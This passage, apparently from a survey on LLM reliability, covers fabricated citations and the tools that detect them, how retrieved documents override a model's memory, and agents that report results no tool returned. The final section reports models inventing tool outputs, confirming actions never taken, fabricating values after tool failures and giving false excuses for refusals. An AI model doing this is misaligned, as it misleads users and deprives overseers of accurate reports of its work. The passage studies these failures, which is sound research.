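Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used a similar lookup, with OpenAlex as a third database, on 69,557 references from ten models. A language model with web search, rather than a person, checked 75 references that the lookup had classed as invented and judged 8 to be real, so that count is uncertain. The same model judged 71 of 75 references just below Naser's threshold for a confirmed match to be real, whereas few of Zhao, Tang and Qian's unresolved references were. The two studies' measures of title similarity may explain part of this difference. Naser's measure divides the number of words two titles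 share by the number of words that appear in either. An invented three-word title whose words all appear in a real nine-word title therefore scores only a third, whereas token-set ratio would usually give it a perfect score. Naser reports fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but these rates are probably too high because they count references just below the threshold as fabricated.

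### How many invented references get published?

Papers contained references that no database could match long before language models existed, because of typing errors, obscure sources and software that misread the page. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, use this as a baseline. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. In simplified form, their estimate is

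invented references = all references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models)

They first searched for each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that weren't academic works, and extracting the titles again reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

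The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess over the earlier level was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mostly social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones. When bioRxiv preprints later appeared in PubMed Central as journal articles, 85% of their unmatched references were still there.

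This method can't identify which references are invented, and it attributes the whole increase to language models. Databases take time to list new papers, so some of the excess in the latest months could be real papers not yet listed. On the other hand, the search accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so an invented reference that authors copied from one another would pass. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the view that language models caused the increase.

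GPTZero looked for individual fabricated references in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, and published 100 that a person had confirmed. The company's article gives the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, and Fortune (2026) reported at least 53, or 1.1% of those scanned. One reference listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and others had "Firstname Lastname". All the affected papers had passed at least three reviewers.

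The true number is probably higher. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that were likely fabricated. It counts only works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, so a looser definition can't explain the gap. More likely, GPTZero published only the cases it had confirmed, while Russinovich and colleagues counted likely ones. Their automatic check cost about four cents per paper in one scan.

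### Why real references get flagged

A checker can fail by passing an invented reference or by flagging a real one. The second error is the main obstacle in practice. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared a program that only looks up DOIs and twelve language models without search tools on the same references. They also tested models that could query databases and their own rule-based program, bibtex-updater. They made many of the fabricated references by altering real ones.

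The last column below applies each tool's two error rates to a collection in which 2% of references are fabricated, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Fabricated references caught | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right, at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no search | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
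| GPT-5.1, no search | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more fabrications but also flagged nearly half of the real references. Kim and colleagues found that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Suppose three databases each lack 10% of real papers, and that the gaps are independent. A model that flags a reference when *any* database lacks it would flag 27% of real papers (1 − 0.9³), while one that flags it only when *all* three lack it would flag 0.1%. In practice the gaps overlap, because an obscure paper is likely to be missing from all three, but the second rule still flags far fewer real papers.

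In the last row of the table, bibtex-updater avoids the problem by settling the clear cases itself and passing only the uncertain ones to a model. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit. Even at these rates, only about one flag in ten would be right on arXiv, if 0.39% of references there are invented, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate.

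Models without search also tend to flag papers published after their training data ends. On real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's rate of false flags rose from 41% to 76%. The newest Claude models in the comparison showed no such rise, though Kim and colleagues can't rule out that these models had memorised the papers.

Messy references cause more false flags than tidy ones. In *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 real references in a set built from clean database records, but 1,379 of 2,889 in a set taken from actual manuscripts and online records. GPTZero's tool flagged 1,358 of the same 2,889 real references and caught 338 of the set's 467 fake ones, or 72%, although the company claims to catch 99 out of 100 flawed citations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPTZero, which ignores mistakes a person might plausibly make, whereas Shi and colleagues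 count a reference as fake if any field doesn't match the record. Their own system caught 444 of the 467 fake references and flagged 149 real ones. About three quarters of its flags were right in this set, where 14% of the references were fake. If only 2% were fake and its error rates stayed the same, about 27% of its flags would be right.

The system in *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the closest real paper in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then on the web if necessary. A language model then compares that paper with the reference and gives a score from 0 to 10, which two thresholds turn into a label of exact, minor error or major error. On 792 physics references, the F1 score was 98.3% for invented papers and 81.7% for real papers with wrong details.

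The first figure is close to a best case, because 85% of the original references were on arXiv, where a real paper is easy to find. In the same experiment, web search raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average across the three labels from 68.7% to 81.2%, and the model averaged 88.7% as part of the full system.

### An automatic checker at ICLR

ICLR used an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions, and people made the final decision. ICLR (2026) says the software extracted each paper's references and looked them up in several databases and on the web. It had "a significant false positive rate", which the organisers don't quantify. Some false positives occurred because an author had translated a foreign paper's title into English, so the search couldn't find it.

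Area chairs, who oversee reviews for a group of papers, examined the flagged references first, and the programme chairs then rechecked them all. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without further review, but authors could appeal.

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions. At 50 references each, that would be nearly a million references, and a checker that flags 5% of real ones would produce almost 49,000 false alarms. Checking only accepted papers reduces the work, but authors then learn about flagged references very late. ACL, a conference on language processing, did this in 2026 and rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after experts confirmed the flags.

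The human check matters because a false flag can make somebody lose a publication. ICLR treats fabricated references as a violation of its code of ethics. Even a correctly flagged reference can be less damning than it seems. After GPTZero published its list, one team whose paper was listed replied that an error had occurred in generating a reference, and named the real paper they had meant to cite.

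### What a lookup cannot settle

Many lookups fail because the databases are incomplete. Coverage is worst for small journals, theses, archival documents, work in languages other than English and very recent papers. As with quotations, it is safer to report a reference as "not found" than as invented.

Databases can also list invented papers. When a published article cites one, Google Scholar may create an entry for it from the reference alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. A checker that accepts any matching title will count these papers as real, so it should require the paper itself or a publisher's record.

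Researchers also disagree about what counts as a fabricated reference. If a reference to *MuSR* gets only the conference wrong, Russinovich and colleagues don't count it as fabricated, Khajavi and colleagues call it a minor error, and Shi and colleagues call it fake. When Kim and colleagues counted it as a false accusation to flag a reference to a real work with wrong details, bibtex-updater alone did better than the two-stage version, which had previously done best. A checker can avoid much of this dispute by reporting which field is wrong instead of giving a single verdict.

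A reference can also be correct in every field but useless as evidence. If a model cites *MuSR* for a claim about vaccines, the lookup gives the reference a perfect score. Zhao, Wang and colleagues believe that real papers cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented ones, and HalluHard, a benchmark of cited answers, tests for this error. To catch it, a checker has to read the paper and compare it with the claim, which is harder when the full text is behind a paywall.

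## Why can an observation override what the model would have said?

Looking something up improves an answer only if the result changes what the model writes, and sometimes it doesn't. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA, an open model from Meta, a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. They asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, and the model answered "Two", which had been correct until 2022.

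A disagreement like this between the context and a model's parametric knowledge is called a knowledge conflict. In most experiments, recent models answer from the context, even though the weights that hold the old answer haven't changed. This is partly due to probability and partly due to how the network combines information and what its training rewarded.

### A different input gives different probabilities

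The model gives each possible answer y to a question x a probability p(y | x). Adding a document c to the context changes this probability to p(y | x, c). In the text the model trained on, what follows a statement usually agrees with it, so the document tends to make answers that agree with it more probable.

Bayes' rule describes how far a document should shift the balance between two answers:

odds after = odds before × K

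K is how many times more likely this document is to exist if the first answer is right than if the second is. Suppose LLaMA gives "three", the right answer, a probability of 0.05 and "two" a probability of 0.70 (these numbers are invented). The odds for "three" are then 0.05 to 0.70, or 1 to 14. For a document that lists all three wins, K might be 100, which makes the odds 100 to 14, or about 7 to 1. For an article that only describes celebrations in Buenos Aires in December 2022, K might be 5, which makes the odds 5 to 14, so "two" is still almost three times as likely as "three".

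K must exceed 14 for the document to override the model's answer here. If the model were more confident, with a probability of 0.95 for "two" and 0.001 for "three", K would have to exceed 950, and even the list of wins would not change the answer.

Nothing forces a language model to obey this rule, and models follow it only loosely. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one in which they had often altered the answer. The more probable a model's original answer was, the less often it adopted the document's, as the rule predicts. But the effect was gentle. When the probability of the original answer rose by 10 points, the share of answers that followed the document fell by only 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. With two candidate answers and a K of 100, the rule gives a different curve. The document's answer should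 get 99% if the original answer stood at 0.50, 92% if it stood at 0.90, and only 50% if it stood at 0.99. (Averaging over documents of different strengths would blur this curve, so the mismatch is weak evidence by itself.)

Better evidence comes from how models react to changes that add no information. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts that state a false fact, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask about it. Stating the falsehood twice instead of once made every model in the Pythia family prefer the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases, though repetition doesn't make a statement more likely to be true. Inserting about a hundred words on plant cells between the statement and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same passage lowered the rate in several other model families.

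The wording of the question made the largest difference. Qwen3-14B never preferred the true capital over the false one when the prompt ended with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". "Of course" presumably comes before a well-known fact more often than before something the previous sentence has just introduced. The model predicts how the text continues, and a document influences that prediction only as part of the text.

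### Copying and recall inside the network

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time and seems to store many facts. Each component adds a vector to a running total. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every possible next token, so one component can raise the score of "London" while another raises the score of "Warsaw".

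Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for the components on each side. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts in the same form as the one about Poland. For each attention head they calculated

d = o · (u_London − u_Warsaw)

where o is the vector that the head adds to the total, and u_London and u_Warsaw are the vectors that the model uses to turn the total into scores for the two cities. A positive d means that the head pushes towards the city in the context, and a negative d means that it pushes towards the memorised one. Yu and colleagues called the two kinds in-context heads and memory heads.

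Yu and colleagues then tested whether these heads control the answer. Pythia-1.4B ordinarily gave the city from the context 26% of the time and the true capital 43% of the time. When they multiplied the output of a single memory head by −0.7, the model gave the city from the context 86.2% of the time and the true capital 4% of the time. A negative factor reverses the head's contribution, which goes further than switching the head off, but the effect is still large for one of the model's 384 heads.

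Pushing the model towards the true capitals was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised their share only from 43% to 50%, perhaps because the feed-forward parts hold much of the stored knowledge. The head is also specialised, with weights that favour geographical words. When Yu and colleagues used the same setting on other kinds of facts, such as which company developed a product, the model gave fewer answers from memory, fewer from the prompt, and more that were neither.

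Later work suggests that heads don't divide so neatly into these two kinds. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes factual recall as the sum of four separate mechanisms. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) finds that a head which helps recall capital cities is also active in tasks that depend only on the context.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that the same head can work against the context's answer in one text and support it in another. They switched off one head at a time in Gemma, a small model from Google, and measured how the probabilities changed. They then took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when the conflict was a single false sentence. When the conflict was a coherent false paragraph, two of those four heads had the opposite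 effect when removed. Removing one of them raised the probability of the context's answer by 13 points in the first case and lowered it by 17 in the second. A head's contribution depends on the output of earlier layers, which changes with the text.

Interventions that work separately can also interfere with each other. With a coherent false paragraph in the context, Gemma gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues got steadier results by choosing only heads that helped in every kind of conflict and running the model twice. The first run records those heads' normal outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them. This almost completely reversed the preference for the context, even with coherent paragraphs.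 So it is possible to control which source the model follows, but turning a single head up or down isn't a reliable way to do it.

Fouilhé and colleagues also decoded each layer's running total as if it were the final one, and found that the two competing answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. They then tried the statement "The capital of Poland is *not* London", which barely reduced the smallest Pythia model's preference for London but reduced the largest model's by 42 points. The smallest model seems to copy the name largely regardless of the sentence around it.

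### What training rewards

Pretraining already teaches a model both to copy and to recall. A name that has appeared once in an article will probably appear again, so copying it is often the best prediction. At other times the next word isn't in the text so far, and the model can predict it only from its weights. In a theoretical analysis, Li and colleagues attribute knowledge conflicts to the fact that training calls for copying and recall at different moments, while a prompt calls for both at once when a document contradicts a stored fact.

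Later training can make a model rely more on documents and less on memory. Shi and colleagues measured this with NQ-Swap, a test that pairs each question with a document in which the original answer has been replaced with a random name. A model scores a point for giving the replacement. Six base models scored between 9.6% and 19.1%. Two sizes of FLAN-T5, which Google had trained further on a large collection of tasks with instructions, scored 71.4% and 73.0%.

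FLAN-T5 had an advantage, because its training tasks included the dataset that NQ-Swap comes from. The base models also did poorly with unaltered documents, scoring 22% to 32% while FLAN-T5 scored 82% to 86%. When the documents were altered, the base models kept 40% to 71% of their scores and FLAN-T5 kept 85% to 87%. The difference is smaller by this fairer measure, but still large.

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similar effect for models trained to answer from several retrieved passages at once. It uses the memorisation ratio:

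M = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

On altered passages, M was below 3.6% for one dataset and below 8.5% for another. Training had rewarded these models for finding answers in passages, and they kept doing so when the passages were false. Reinforcement learning with a search engine should have a similar effect, since a model that ignores its search results gets no reward when its own answer is wrong.

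Not all later training works in this direction. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their released versions. The later training reduced memorised answers by an average of 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family, but raised them by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral. All the models were given plain text to continue, without the chat format normally used with the released versions, so these numbers may not describe how the models behave in a chat product. They do show that this kind of training does not guarantee that a model will defer to documents.

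### Strengthening the document's pull

Context-aware decoding, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, increases a document's influence without any further training. For each token, the model calculates its scores twice, once with the document and once without. The software then combines them:

new score(y) = (1 + α) × score(y | c, x) − α × score(y | x)

The software turns the new scores into probabilities in the usual way and picks a token, and the model continues from there. Both calculations also include the part of the answer that the model has already written. If α is 0, this is ordinary decoding. A larger α favours tokens that the document made more probable and penalises those that the model would have written anyway.

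In terms of the odds, the method raises K to a power:

odds after = odds before × K^(1 + α)

With α = 1, the value Shi and colleagues used for knowledge conflicts, the method squares the document's effect. The article about celebrations in Buenos Aires, which favoured "three" by only 5 to 1, now counts as 25 to 1. The odds become 25 to 14 in favour of "three", the right answer. With α = 0.5, the article would count as about 11 to 1, and "two" would still lead.

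On NQ-Swap's altered documents, the larger LLaMA model's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. On unaltered documents it rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, so the method also helped when there was no deliberate conflict. FLAN-T5, which already relied heavily on documents, gained two to four points on the altered documents and lost about as much on the unaltered ones. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) is a follow-up meant to prevent regressions.

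The method roughly doubles the computation for each token and needs access to the model's scores, which many commercial services don't provide. Squaring K also increases a document's influence in exactly the same way whether the document is accurate or misleading. On NQ-Swap, for example, a model does well by repeating a falsehood that somebody planted in the document.

### When does the document win?

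Early experiments suggested that models tend to keep their learned answers when a passage contradicts them. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) introduced the technique behind NQ-Swap, replacing the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. The models it tested often still gave the original answer, especially on questions that resembled their training data. When a word replaced a number, they did so at least 83% of the time.

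Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected a flaw in the passages. Swapping a name can produce a sentence that describes London as the capital of the USA and the site of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT responded to that sentence with "Washington D.C.", the answer that the rest of the sentence still supports. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write coherent passages supporting false answers. One says that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the government's official website, and mentions the royal palace and the museums.

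Coherent passages were far more effective. Xie and colleagues tested eight models on questions for which each model had given a consistent answer from memory. On PopQA, whose questions each ask for a single fact, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 when the context contained only passages against that answer. No model exceeded 15.8%. On StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions take several steps of reasoning, six of the eight models stayed below 20%, but two versions of Vicuna, an open model, reached 32.1% and 44.9%. The instructions told the models to answer from the evidence, and another language model had written the passages, which could make them unusually persuasive to a language model. Still, Fouilhé and colleagues later found that replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage increased the share of answers that followed it in all 31 of their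 models, by a median of 19 points.

The result changed when the context also contained a passage supporting the model's own answer. With one passage on each side, GPT-4's memorisation ratio on PopQA rose to 65.4%. With two passages against its answer and one for it, GPT-4 still kept the answer about half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though some of it may be reasonable, because evenly split evidence gives little reason to change an answer in which the model already had fairly high confidence.

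A model's certainty about the stored fact matters too. Yu and colleagues found that Pythia models were more likely to give the true capital if the country appeared often in their training data. Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed this for 17 of their 31 models, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Perhaps those models trained on so much text that they learned even rarely mentioned countries thoroughly. Qwen3's training data is also private, so Fouilhé and colleagues used frequencies in public text instead, and these may not match it well.

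Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested newer models with 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. The study sorted the questions into three groups by how many people visit the subject's Wikipedia page, as a sign of how firmly a model has stored the fact. Each prompt contained one false sentence, such as a wrong director for a film, followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 gave the false answer between 94% and 100% of the time, whether the subject was obscure or famous. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, giving the false answer on 94.7% of the questions about obscure subjects but 72.0% of those about famous ones.

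Some of Llama's resistance came from absurd replacements. One sentence gave the father of the American senator Rand Paul as Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king who lived nearly four thousand years ago. (Most of the cases, however, involved facts that Llama had got right without any document.)

These results seem to clash with those of Or (2026) in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). He tested GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, replacing the correct answer in each document with an invented one. He reports that GPT-4o-mini overrode the document in 47.1% of conflicts, the largest Qwen model in 42.5%, and the two smaller ones in 34.9% and 33.1%.

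Or's method explains much of the difference. His documents have the same weakness as the early swaps, because the rest of the text still fits the original answer. More importantly, an "override" appears to mean that the original answer kept an average probability above 0.05 per token. If the model gave the document's answer 0.90 and the original 0.06, that would apparently count as an override, although the model would almost always write the document's answer. The figures suggest that the model still gives its stored answer some probability, but they don't show that models reject a third or more of the documents they read.

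Xie and colleagues, Fouilhé and colleagues, and Or all found that larger models tend to keep their memorised answers more often, at least when the conflict is a crude swap or a bare false statement. This is partly because small models often have no memorised answer to keep. For example, none of the small Pythia and GPT-2 models could name the author of any book in Fouilhé and colleagues' set, so the context had no memorised answer to override. But GPT-5.5, surely a far larger model than any of these, accepted nearly every false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's first test.

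He found that the instruction had the strongest influence on whether the models used their stored answers. He gave them 100 questions, each with a document that stated a falsehood. When he told them to use only the document, all five models followed the falsehood every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%, but Llama still followed it 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek 70.8%.

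### Why answering first makes a difference

In another version of the experiment, Jeripity Venkata let the model answer from memory first. He then kept this answer in the conversation as the model's own message and followed it with the false sentence and the same question. The table shows how often each model adopted the falsehood.

| Model | False sentence only, obscure subject | False sentence only, famous subject | After its own answer, obscure subject | After its own answer, famous subject |
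|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

For Llama, the share fell from 84.6% to 53.8% as the subjects became better known. Claude and GPT-5.5, which had accepted almost everything in the first version, now kept their own answer on more than a quarter of the famous subjects. Gemini hardly changed. DeepSeek gave its own answer only about a fifth of the time. It appears the most resistant in the figures because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

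Whether the model answers before or after reading a document should matter, because an answer it has already written becomes part of the context and makes the same answer more probable the next time. In the World Cup example, a document that favours "three" by 100 to 1 makes "three" more probable than "two" by about 7 to 1. If the model has already written "two", and this favours "two" by another 10 to 1, the odds for "three" fall to 100 to 140, so "two" remains more probable despite the document. Inside the network, attention heads that copy from the context now have two answers to copy, and one of them matches the answer stored in the feed-forward layers.

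The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier answer, because the follow-up message also began with "New source disagrees", which could make a model more cautious. Another version left out that phrase and reminded the model of its earlier answer inside the user's message. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time in this version, compared with 84.0% overall when its answer appeared in the conversation as its own message. Jeripity Venkata concludes that models treat an answer in their own message differently from a user's reminder of it. That seems likely, but the phrase "New source disagrees" could account for some of the gap.

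An agent should search before it answers. In a ReAct loop, the first observation usually arrives before the model has written an answer, although a thought can already contain a guess. Checking a finished draft in the same conversation is riskier because the model's answer is already in the context. This is another reason to hide the draft, as Chain-of-Verification does, or to check each claim in a fresh context.

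The order of the documents can also matter. Xie and colleagues gave each model one passage supporting its own answer and one contradicting it, and varied which came first. PaLM2's memorisation ratio on PopQA was 38.6% when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came second, so the model favoured the later passage. ChatGPT tended to favour the first passage, and the order made little difference to GPT-4.

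### The override works for false observations too

An observation therefore tends to replace the model's answer, but does not always do so. It is more likely to when the text is coherent, when the stored fact is weak, when the instructions favour the document, and when the model has not yet answered. Only some of these conditions are related to whether the observation is true.

*ClashEval* measures how often a model follows a document that contradicts its own answer. The table gives the share of answers that followed the document, first when only the document was right and then when only the model's own answer was right. Both measurements use the same questions, which cover drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places.

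| Model | Followed the document when it was right | Followed the document when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 52.9% |

These models are all from 2024 or earlier. Every model followed correct documents more often than wrong ones, so the models had some ability to tell them apart. That ability varied widely and didn't match how capable the models were in general. For example, GPT-4o, which led a popular ranking of chat models at the time, abandoned a correct answer for a false document about twice as often as Claude Opus did.

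The models resisted false information in a document mostly when it was implausible. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 30 mg when the document gave that figure, and to 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg. When the document gave 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg. A small error is therefore more dangerous than a wild one, and a person checking the facts is also more likely to overlook the small one.

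Even so, the documents helped much more than they hurt on these questions. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of them correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one. With a wrong document, it would answer only about 15% correctly, because it kept just 32.7% of the answers it had right without one. At these rates, documents would improve GPT-4o's accuracy as long as fewer than about 60% of them were wrong. These questions are hard to answer from memory, though, particularly the ones about recent news. Correct documents would help much less if a model already answered nearly every question correctly, and wrong ones could do just as much harm.

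Adding more documents made the models less likely to follow either a false document or a correct one. When Wu and colleagues put four more passages on similar subjects alongside the altered one, GPT-4o followed the false document 38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%. (The 58.2% comes from a separate analysis and differs slightly from the figure in the table.) It also followed correct documents a little less often, 86.8% of the time instead of 90.3%. Claude Opus's use of correct documents fell more, from 90.1% to 77.8%, than its use of false ones, which fell from 28.7% to 23.7%.

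They also tried a simple way of choosing between the two answers. The model answers with and without the document, and the software keeps the answer in which the model was more confident. Models are nearly always confident when they copy from a document, so the software compares each answer's confidence with the usual level for answers of its kind. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, on a measure that covers cases where the document or the model was right. But it also kept a wrong answer more often when the document was right, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

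## When do agents report results that no tool returned?

In experiments on knowledge conflicts, researchers put a document into the model's context and see whether the model follows it. A working agent has to fetch the document first, and its loop can run from start to finish without any evidence entering the context. The answer may still read as if it came from a successful search. This happens in four main ways:

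1. The harness never runs the tool, and the model writes the result itself.
2. The tool runs but returns nothing usable, such as a blank field.
3. The query contains a name or code that the model invented, so the tool looks up something that doesn't exist.
4. The tool returns an empty result, and the model takes this as proof that there is nothing to find.

### Answers without a tool call

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A run counted as fabricated tool use if the answer stated a result or a completed action when no tool had returned any output. For example, a run would count if the agent gave the temperature in Mumbai without looking it up or confirmed an appointment it had never booked.

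The rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These are lower bounds, because the rule that classified the runs missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged. Gurram had also replaced one argument of the first tool call in these runs with a wrong value, to study a different kind of error. This change is unlikely to have caused the fabrication, since an agent that executes no call has no argument to replace.

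Much of the fault lay with the harness. It used a ReAct prompt but set no stop sequence, so nothing halted the model after it had written an action. The parser, the code that reads the model's text, also looked for a final answer before it looked for an action. A failed run went like this:

1. The model writes an action, such as a weather lookup for Mumbai.
2. It keeps going and writes a final answer that includes a temperature.
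3. The parser finds the final answer and ends the task.
4. The weather lookup never runs.

The nine commercial models produced 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote an action and a final answer in one completion (one uninterrupted stretch of output). So in nearly all of these runs the model did request a tool, but the harness dropped the request.

Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of its runs with this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling. These figures don't measure fabrication, but across the 13 agents, those that called tools less often generally fabricated more (a rank correlation of 0.88).

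The rates were measured in that harness with models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't predict how often a current agent with function calling would fabricate results. Simulating the tools seems to have made little difference to the rates. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a separate set of 80 tasks, the models fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

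This kind of fabrication is hard to spot by reading the answer. Three people judged 100 of the runs against short descriptions of the tasks. Gurram then recomputed what the tools should have returned, and found eight cases in which most of the judges had accepted a plausible result from an agent that had run no tool. Automatic scoring can miss fabrication even more easily. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program searched its answers for words from the task description, but 5.6% when a program checked the tool calls and the values.

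### When the tool returns nothing usable

A stop sequence doesn't help when the tool runs and fails. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 test items about 16 kinds of fictional internal system, such as a bank's accounts or a shop's inventory. For each item, the model must call a tool to look up an exact value, and the tool returns one of eight kinds of failure however often the model retries. Because the systems are fictional, the answers can't be in the model's weights.

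Sethi and colleagues called an answer dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's result couldn't support. They also counted the rare refusals that gave a false excuse, such as "I am not able to access account balances" from a model that had a tool for accessing them.

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, required it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The table covers the 688 items in which the requested value was within the tool's declared scope, 86 for each kind of failure.

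| What the tool returned | Status in the result | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Text cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

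When the result had an error status, none of the 172 answers was dishonest. When a failed call returned the status "ok", the model had to infer the failure from the content, and it often answered anyway.

The 45.3% figure probably overstates the problem, because Sethi and colleagues count repeating unusable content as fabrication. They treat "the balance is [REDACTED]" the same as an invented balance of $4,182.30, although a user would notice the redaction but believe the invented number.

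Overall, 14.10% of the answers were dishonest. Removing the instruction to rely on the tool's value lowered this only to 10.17%. Sethi and colleagues also examined the prompts that come with nine software frameworks for building agents. None of these prompts included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine frameworks, the rate was 24.67%.

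The best remedy was to require one extra line before the answer, declaring the retrieval either OK or FAILED. This cut the rate of dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% (from 97 answers to 6). Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, cut the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. The declaration may also help because it becomes part of the context, and an invented balance is unlikely to follow a statement that the retrieval FAILED.

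This evidence has some gaps. The instruction also lists the kinds of result that count as failures, and the list closely matches the benchmark's own, which may account for some of the improvement. Every item was a failure, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would declare FAILED when the tool had worked. Sethi and colleagues did not try the OK/FAILED line on the three other models they tested (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss). All three fabricated more when told to rely on the tool than under a neutral prompt, and less when told to verify the result. The researchers did add the line to the prompts of three frameworks, where it cut dishonest answers by half or more. CrewAI's rate, for instance, fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the systems held back for testing.

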